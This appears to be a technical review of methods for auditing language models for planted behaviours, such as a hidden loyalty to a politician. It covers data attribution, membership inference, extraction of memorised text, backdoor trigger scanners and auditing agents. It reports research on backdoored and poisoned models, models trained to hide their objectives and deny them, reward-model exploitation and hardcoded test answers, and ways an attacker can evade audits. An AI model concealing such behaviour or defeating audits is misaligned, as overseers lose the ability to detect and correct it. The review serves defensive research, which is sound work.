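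Morris and colleagues tested SELECT by fine-tuning models on 10,000 examples, selecting 1,000 substitutes, and training the base model again on the substitutes. They used GPT-2 medium for three classification tasks and Llama 3.2 to predict the next token in web documents. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

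| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics (accuracy) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB, positive or negative reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

SELECT closed between a third and nearly four-fifths of the gap between random texts and the true data. The greedy step was essential. On AG News, taking the individually best-matching texts gave an accuracy of only 48%, well below random selection. On the 1B model, the much simpler method of choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did nearly as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61), but on the 3B model SELECT was clearly better (2.30 against 2.76).

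The public collection also has to suit the task. The AG News model reached 79% accuracy when the collection was Wikipedia passages, compared with 82% when it was AG News itself. Accuracy fell to 36% when the collection was short film reviews, and guessing would give 25%.

### Useful substitutes can look nothing like the original

SELECT's texts were far better for training than random texts but hardly any closer to the hidden data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between each set of texts and the true data, using numerical representations of their meaning. On the 3B Llama model, the distance was 1.329 for SELECT's choices and 1.331 for random texts. The overlap in vocabulary was also the same to within a tenth of a percentage point.

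Morris and colleagues suggest that the public collection closely resembled the true data, leaving little room for improvement. That is possible, but in a separate check the distance fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected texts with true examples, so 1.33 doesn't look like a close match. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the true data in this test was web or Wikipedia passages. On AG News, SELECT's texts were slightly closer to the original than random ones, at a distance of 1.07 against 1.11.

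For classification, the labels may explain much of the success. The fine-tuned model supplies them, so even random texts with these labels carry some of what it learned. An auditor could adapt this method to an assistant by having it answer public questions about elections and using the exchanges as substitute data. A base model trained on them might well favor the same politician as the assistant. But it would have learned the favoritism from the assistant's own answers, so the result would not be evidence of what the original dialogues looked like.

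SELECT picking a text is not evidence that the model trained on it, and the same is true of any score on substitute data. The exception would be a public collection that happens to contain the real data. When Morris and colleagues mixed the true examples into the collection, the results improved as the share of true examples rose from about 10% to about 90%. Planted dialogues are unlikely to be public, and if they were, they would be a tiny fraction of any large collection.

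Rarity is also a problem in the weight difference itself. Suppose the planted dialogues account for 5% of its length and push in a direction of their own. A set of texts that ignored them completely could still match the whole difference with a cosine similarity of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.999,$$

where 1 is a perfect match. SELECT would have almost no reason to include a text about the politician.

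The auditor can improve the odds by subtracting the weights of the model's closest ancestor. If the assistant is a modified copy of another public assistant, subtracting that assistant's weights leaves only the modification. Subtracting the original base model's weights instead would mix the modification with all the ordinary fine-tuning that came before it. The auditor needs to know the model's ancestry and have the closest ancestor's weights.

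SELECT also assumes that the auditor knows how many steps the fine-tuning took and which optimizer it used (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). Knowing the optimizer seems less important. Morris and colleagues tested nine combinations of actual and assumed optimizers on the 1B model, most of them mismatched, and perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with at least 3.39 for random texts.

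### How WARP estimates the mixture

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two sets of weights to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains, such as news, code and medicine.

WARP starts by creating artificial checkpoints between the two models, much as SELECT does:

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t\,\theta_f, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1.$$

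The auditor supplies a small set of sample texts from each domain. At every checkpoint, WARP measures how strongly training on each sample would push the model toward the finished weights:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla_\theta L(x_i, \tilde\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_f - \tilde\theta_t)}{\lVert \theta_f - \tilde\theta_t \rVert}.$$

It rescales these scores at each checkpoint and averages them within each domain. A domain that made up much of the data should have a high average, because training on its texts would move the weights in the direction that fine-tuning moved them.

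WARP can convert the averages into proportions in two ways. The simpler one applies the softmax, a fixed formula that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The other uses a small neural network. To train it, the auditor fine-tunes the base model many times on mixtures with known proportions and gives the network the scores from each run.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, using four datasets with three to ten categories each. They treated each category as a domain and fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples per dataset. The table gives the average error in a domain's share, in percentage points, using the best result for each version of WARP.

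| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Counting texts whose loss fell during fine-tuning | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The second row is a simple form of membership inference. Huang and colleagues' results for BERT contradict their claim that even the fixed formula beats all the baselines. WARP's trained network has the lowest average error on both models, but the simple count beats it on two of the four datasets for each model.

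The artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones. With checkpoints saved during the actual fine-tuning, the trained network's error was 7.4 points on BERT and 12.1 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues think the real checkpoints did worse because real training is noisy. If the result holds for larger models, auditors lose little here by not having the developer's checkpoints.

WARP needs labeled samples from the same source as the hidden data, which Huang and colleagues had because they built the datasets themselves. An outside auditor would have to guess the list of domains and find public examples of each. If the list had no entry for political dialogues, WARP would assign their share to other domains. Even with the right list, 500 planted dialogues in a million examples could go undetected, because they are only 0.05% of the data and WARP's error on GPT-2 is about 200 times that. Huang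 and colleagues leave open how WARP would perform on large models with several stages of fine-tuning.

WARP needs a copy of the model from before the training in question, so it applies to fine-tuning. For pretraining, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two other sources of evidence, the tokenizer and the mixture of topics in text that the model generates. Developers build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from a sample of text, and an outsider can use it to approximately reconstruct that sample's mixture. An auditor can't use the tokenizer to detect a planted fine-tuning set, because the developer built the tokenizer before training the model.

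### Reading topics from the weight difference

An auditor can also examine the weight difference without a collection of candidate texts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the change in each layer's weights into separate directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top.$$

When a layer's input resembles the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds a vector along $u_i$ to the layer's output, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million transcripts through three public assistants and found the ones that matched each direction most and least strongly. A language model then summarized what those transcripts had in common.

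The summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned Chinese political essays and emoji. In a follow-up test with prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare its summaries with a sample of the data.

The match was poor for politics. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's sampled examples were political, but no direction had a political summary. Zhong and Raghunathan plausibly argue that some data may be present without changing the model's behavior much. Summaries that don't mention politics therefore would not rule out political training data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the data but accounted for three directions. This is a hopeful sign that a rare topic can show up, although it rests on three or four examples in each sample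 of 3,000. The method finds only behavior that appears in the transcripts, so it would miss a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid needing transcripts by translating each direction into a ranked list of words. For one test model, similar to the politician example, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to take a negative view of Elon Musk and otherwise answer normally. Of the 2,483 training examples, 496 criticized Musk. Their best method ranked a word of negative judgment 20th out of about 72,600.

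They also trained a control model on the same prompts with neutral answers about Musk. None of the methods ranked the negative words high for the control, so those words reflected the planted attitude. But a related method for finding triggers ranked Musk's name at or near the top for both models. An auditor who saw only the name would know that the fine-tuning data discussed Musk, but not whether it was hostile.

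The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the negative words by comparing the answers of the planted model and its control, while an auditor would have to notice them in a long list of unrelated words. Planted examples also made up 20% to 50% of the data in all their models, and they expect that in a large, ordinary fine-tune the legitimate changes could crowd out the planted ones.

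Someone who expects such an audit can also evade it. In another model from Petrowitsch and colleagues, a trigger made the assistant bring up whales, and the best method ranked a whale-related word first. Reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, moved that word to 101st. The reordering didn't affect methods that compare the two models' activations (the values computed inside them as they process text), so the researchers recommend using both kinds of method.

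One weakness of activation methods is that they can miss fine-tuning data that was mixed with ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base on the first few tokens of random web text. The differences revealed the fine-tuning topic in many test models, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Dialogues planted in a large general dataset would be similarly hard to detect with this method.

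### Testing whether a document was in the data

Sometimes the auditor suspects that the assistant trained on a specific text, such as a file of dialogues praising the politician that turned up on a public website. Testing this requires membership inference.

The basic test computes a text's average loss per token and classifies the text as a member if that loss is below some threshold, because training on a text lowers its loss. But some texts are easier to predict than others. A speech full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it, and a page of serial numbers has a high loss even if it was in the corpus.

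Researchers score these tests on texts they know were in the training data (members) or were not (non-members). The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For accusations about individual documents, a more relevant measure is the share of members the test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

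The basic loss test is close to useless on pretraining data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that the Pythia models had seen before a certain point in training with texts scheduled for later. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in membership. The loss test and five more elaborate ones all had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that larger models train on more data with fewer repetitions, so each text leaves a weaker trace.

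Stronger tests correct for difficulty by comparing the model with reference models that never saw the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to measure how well such tests can work. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw each text once. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outside auditor could not run this attack, because the reference models have to train on samples of the same corpus.

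Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the clearest measurement, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B with thousands of new documents inserted. They chose these documents at random, one from each pair matched for source, length and difficulty. The released model had trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

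Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This increase is easy to detect across thousands of documents, but individual documents varied too much to reliably identify which ones were in the training data.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the loss alone | 0.519 | not reported |
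| The public checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The nearly perfect reference | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection. An auditor is most likely to have the reference in the second row.

Even with the best reference, the standard test caught only 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If an auditor screened 100,000 documents, 200 of them from the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000. A refined version that allows for noise in each document's score caught 8.8%, which would still produce far more false flags than correct ones.

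Planted examples may be easier to detect than this, because people who plant a behavior often repeat it. In the same study, the effect on scientific papers grew in proportion to the number of copies. The test detected 6% of papers the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are each based on only about 100 pairs. After the full official fine-tuning recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

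Documents from the fine-tuning data can also be easier to identify, because an auditor can use the base model as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind that needs only one run of each model per document. But using the base model doesn't always help. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.2 3B, comparing with the base model raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 3% to 27% on a news dataset but lowered it from 26% to 8% on a set of medical instructions. An auditor who doesn't know how the model was fine-tuned can't predict which test will work better.

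### False positives from date and subject

A membership test can appear to succeed because the two groups of texts differ in something besides membership. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* cites a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than any real membership test on that benchmark, because writing about 2023 uses different words. The auditor would make the same mistake by comparing the politician's old speeches with speeches from after the model's release.

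Using a reference model does not remove the problem. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, most of the inserted text was scientific papers, and the model became better at predicting scientific papers in general. Unseen papers gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, and papers in the training data gained only 0.023 more than that. When 13 unseen papers were compared with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more documents would not have corrected this, because they all shared the same bias.

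This matters a great deal for the file of dialogues, because an assistant that favors the politician will assign a higher probability to almost any praise of him than its base model does. If the auditor compares the dialogues with ordinary conversations, the file will look like training data even if someone wrote it after the model was trained. The comparison texts need to praise the same politician in the same style, and the auditor has to be sure that the model was not trained on them. The best source would be unpublished dialogues by whoever wrote the file, which few auditors could obtain.

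Before running the test, the auditor should train a word-count classifier to tell the two groups apart, as *CheckMIABench* does. If the classifier succeeds without using the model, the groups are too different for a gap in loss to count as evidence of membership.

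## Recovering planted triggers and text from the model itself

An auditor looking mainly for planted behavior can search the model for it directly, without first tracing it to particular texts. Models memorize some of their training data, and a trigger can leave traces in the weights. Researchers at Microsoft used such traces to recover working triggers from 36 of 41 test models that had learned to give one fixed response. Other methods have worked when the auditor already knew which bad behavior to look for, or had the base model for comparison. Trigger recovery is much harder when the behavior depends on a topic or a person instead of a fixed string. These methods can reveal a model's behavior and sometimes what triggers it, but seldom who planted the behavior or which data they used.

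### Why an auditor might skip attribution

If a random-looking code triggers the assistant's favoritism, an auditor can't find the code by computing influence scores on public text. But the model must process prompts with the code differently from prompts without it, or the trigger wouldn't work. Whatever causes that difference is in the weights, which the auditor has in full.

A suspected trigger is also much easier to check than an influence score, which can't be checked properly without retraining the model. To check a trigger, the auditor adds it to a few dozen ordinary prompts and compares the responses with and without it.

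### Text that a model has memorized

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a training text if someone can reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. Extraction is the special case in which the model outputs the text.

Their test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and computes the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

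$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This product is tiny for ordinary text. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average token probability of about 87%.

The test covered 200 books and 14 weights-only models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced almost the whole book.

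A long word-for-word match is far better evidence of membership than the loss tests, which hardly beat guessing on single documents. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) claims membership only for long, nearly verbatim blocks, and usually only for the extracted passages rather than the whole book. An auditor should be equally careful, since a model may have learned a passage from a page that quotes the book. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a text was not in the training data, because models memorize only part of what they train on. The test also requires a copy of the text, which an auditor looking for a planted behavior doesn't have.

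Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) avoid that last requirement in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Assistant models use special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends, and developers usually introduce these tokens only in fine-tuning. If the auditor gives the model only the token that opens a user's message, the model generates a message and often a reply, both of which tend to resemble the fine-tuning data.

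Barbero and colleagues generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 13B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and looked up the nearest real example for each. Many of the generated texts were close copies. One arithmetic question differed from the original mainly in its wrong multiple-choice answers. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for memorization, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least 90% of the data this method can extract.

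This is promising for an auditor, because planted dialogues are likely to be in the fine-tuning data. But Barbero and colleagues could confirm the copies only because they had that data. When they tried the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, they could say only that the output looked like training examples. A loss test can't show whether a text is a copy, because text the model generated usually has a low loss either way.

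Finding rare examples may also take many samples. If 500 of a million fine-tuning examples praise the politician and the model generates each kind of example in proportion to its share of the data, about one output in 2,000 will be relevant. Sampling that many outputs is feasible, but the auditor still has to recognize the relevant one.

### How leaked text can reveal a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that uses this leakage. The scanner needs only the model files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it causes.

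The scanner prompts the model with the tokens that normally come before a user's message and generates text under 510 sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group. This produces a manageable list of candidates, whereas searching all possible phrases would be infeasible.

Next, it scores every candidate string $x$ by adding it to a few generic prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

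$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \Big[ \gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \Big].$$

The first term measures how much the model's attention layers connect the rest of the prompt to the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger connect mostly to one another, so this term is low. The second measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which drops when a trigger forces a particular response. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms.

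Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on other prompts. If one of them makes the model answer unrelated questions in nearly the same way, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced the same hostile sentence over and over. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected more backdoors than two earlier scanners in each of the four model families compared.

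In the other six models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In a fifth, it found a different string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such alternatives are common because many backdoors respond to a fragment or variant of the trigger. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is compromised doesn't need the exact string.

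These results probably overstate how well the scanner would do in a real audit. Half of the examples used to fine-tune these models contained the trigger, as did between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and task. With a few hundred planted examples among a million, the most frequently leaked strings would probably be ordinary phrases, and the scanner would discard the trigger before scoring it. Even in these favorable conditions, the scanner missed some of the five models it failed on because the trigger never made the list of candidates.

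Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and recommends using it as one defense among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable but says it cannot certify a large frontier model.

A model may leak very little about a trigger that is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about Harry Potter that would not have triggered the behavior. The test did not run the full scanner, and each text was only 30 tokens long, but the result suggests that an auditor looking for a secret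 loyalty can't rely on leaked text.

### Searching when the bad behavior is known

Most auditors have some idea of which behavior worries them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a defender who has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and can't be sure that anyone tampered with the model. Apart from the saved exchange, the auditor in the politician example is in almost the same position.

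Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviors were answering harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, responding in a strongly negative tone, and criticizing one named person. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the training data, which is closer to a realistic attack than poisoning half of it.

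The simplest method worked best. It inserts each token from a long list into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behavior follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This test made the search considerably easier. The list held about 24,000 random tokens plus the trigger, and the software inserted each one where the trigger had appeared in the poisoned examples. An auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 23 million responses for a vocabulary the size of Qwen 2.5's (151,665 tokens). A two-token trigger would have about 23 billion possible forms, too many to try one by one.

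Gradient-based search is the usual way to avoid trying every possible trigger. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to choose swaps that should make the bad behavior more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. This kind of search looks for any input that produces the behavior and does not favor the planted trigger.

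Jailbreaks also complicate the simple ranking. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3 4B model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, but poor safety training could also make a model this vulnerable.

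To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they measure $B$, the strength of the model's internal signal for a behavior such as refusal, and compute how the input affects the gradient of $B$:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

Here $x$ is the input in numerical form and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, which measures how strongly the input and the parameters interact in producing the behavior. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the ratio $\rho$ falls. Keeping only candidates with $\rho \le 0.8$ removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The evidence is thin because Hughes and colleagues plot only one average over several attacks for each model size.

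Each of these steps scores responses for the bad behavior, so the software can't rank anything until the auditor defines that behavior. Even a good definition may not be enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted action when they tried to work out a trigger's meaning from a model's internals. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Two of the attacks in ToxScreen resemble a secret loyalty. In one, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behavior, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore find such a backdoor by trying the names of well-known politicians, but might not be able to tell which one the attacker intended.

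In the other attack, the model criticized Elon Musk when he came up, and the poisoned prompts had no inserted trigger. The strongest version for each of the six base models criticized him in 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues say that neither token search nor a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can detect this attack.

The auditor with the saved exchange already has a suspected target, which is a large advantage. A sensible next step would be to ask the assistant the same election questions about several hundred public figures and score each response for favoritism. This needs no gradients, and it could show whether the behavior extends to the politician's party or to questions unrelated to elections.

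### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) never runs the suspect model. Like SELECT, it starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's. It also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Fine-tuning a model to respond to a particular token should change how its early layers process that token more than how they process others. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the software runs the base model to find the typical input $x(k)$ that the token produces at a layer. It then multiplies this input by the change in the layer's weights and measures the size of the result:

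$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x(k) \rVert.$$

A ranking by $\sigma$ alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among the clean versions:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

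Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its $z$ is 0.5. A rare word scores 3, and its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ is 10, so the rare word ranks far higher despite its smaller raw score.

The software reports the token with the highest $z$ at any of the layers it examines. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar scored three cases both with and without the comparison to clean models, and the method succeeded in all three only when the comparison was included, failing in all three without it.

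Khilar also found ways for an informed attacker to defeat the method.

The largest model in the study had 500 million parameters, every backdoor involved the same artificial question-answering task, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on models as large as the ones people use. Two clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate looked backdoored until the software rescaled their weight changes. An outside auditor seldom knows a developer's learning rate, so such false alarms are a real risk.

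The trace is also only a side effect of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method can identify part of a trigger, but it doesn't show how the model carries out the behavior.

### What an investigating agent can find

Some planted behaviors have no trigger to recover, and an auditor may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent could discover such behaviors through open-ended investigation.

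Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, made-up citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It could chat with the suspect model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

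| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic batches of prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with automatic batches | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of each response, with automatic batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
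| Altering internal activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. A second language model made them useful by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the results. Without this second model, the agent often ignored the tools. It never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

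Barbero and colleagues also extracted fine-tuning data by having a model generate the user's messages, and the technique worked here for a similar reason. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it generated user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, but it rarely did with chat alone. An auditor could use the same tool on the politician's assistant and check whether the imaginary users often mention elections.

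Tools that examine a model's internals helped less. On models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. This was partly because the agent often saw relevant evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. Its internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about code. A more capable investigator might get more out of these tools.

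How the models had learned their behavior mattered as much as the tool. On models trained on documents, batches of raw text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The politician's dialogues would be example conversations, so the auditor should expect the harder case.

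None of the 56 models was clean, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. With ten guesses per run, false positives could be common, and an auditor should confirm any suspicion with new prompts before reporting it.

### How this compares with attribution

| Approach | What it needs besides the weights | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked text | Nothing, but confirming a copy takes the real data | Probable training examples |
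| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | A fixed trigger |
| Token ranking | A definition of the bad behavior | A short trigger |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The base model and about five clean versions | Part of a fixed trigger |
| Investigating agent | Nothing | A description of the behavior |
| Influence scores on substitute data | Candidate texts | Kinds of text that would strengthen the behavior |
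| Influence scores on the real data | The corpus | Training examples that probably contributed |

A recovered trigger can be better evidence of intent than any score on substitute data. Training on ordinary news coverage might make a model favor a politician by accident, but it is very unlikely to make the favoritism depend on a meaningless code. The auditor should still look at what the trigger does, because some developers plant harmless triggers as fingerprints to identify copies of their models. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these fingerprints.

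The trigger doesn't identify who planted it, because a contractor, an insider, or someone who modified the model after release could have used the same one. The auditor can narrow this down by trying the trigger on earlier versions of the model. If the developer's original doesn't respond to the trigger and a redistributed copy does, someone probably planted it between the two versions. That points to a stage in the supply chain, and perhaps to the organization that ran it, but not to a dataset or a person.

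Leaked text comes closer to identifying the data. An auditor who extracts what looks like a planted dialogue can search for it online and might find the public dataset it came from. The auditor can also add it to the candidates for influence scoring, but a high score would be weak confirmation, because the score is computed from the same model that generated the text. The auditor would need the developer's data to establish that the dialogue was in the corpus and that it contributed to the favoritism.

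## What auditors gain when they do have the training data

An auditor who has the training data is much more likely to find a planted behavior than one who can only question the model. Most of the measured gain comes from reading the data, which doesn't require computing gradients. Attribution can help when the harmful examples look ordinary, although most of the evidence comes from data that nobody tried to disguise. Reading the data fails almost completely against the best-disguised attack, and the researchers who built it did not try attribution against it.

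### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, which are programs that score responses during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. The training data included synthetic documents describing those errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. Those three teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

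This doesn't isolate the value of the data, because the losing team lacked the weights too. No team was in the position of the auditor in the politician example, who has only the weights. The game also used no clean model, so it did not measure how often a team would make a false accusation.

AI agents later played the same game. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and semantic search of the training data, which looks for texts by meaning instead of exact wording. Semantic search had an unusual advantage here because some of the documents explained the errors that the model had learned to exploit, whereas someone planting a secret loyalty would have little reason to include a description of it.

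### Reading the data compared with questioning the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of the data more directly in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They took the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch harmful jobs before release. Their auditor, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent, investigated each job and rated its risk from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, it audited eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five benign ones, 20 times each.

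| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| The data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
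| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The AUC here is the probability that an attack gets a higher risk rating than an innocent job.

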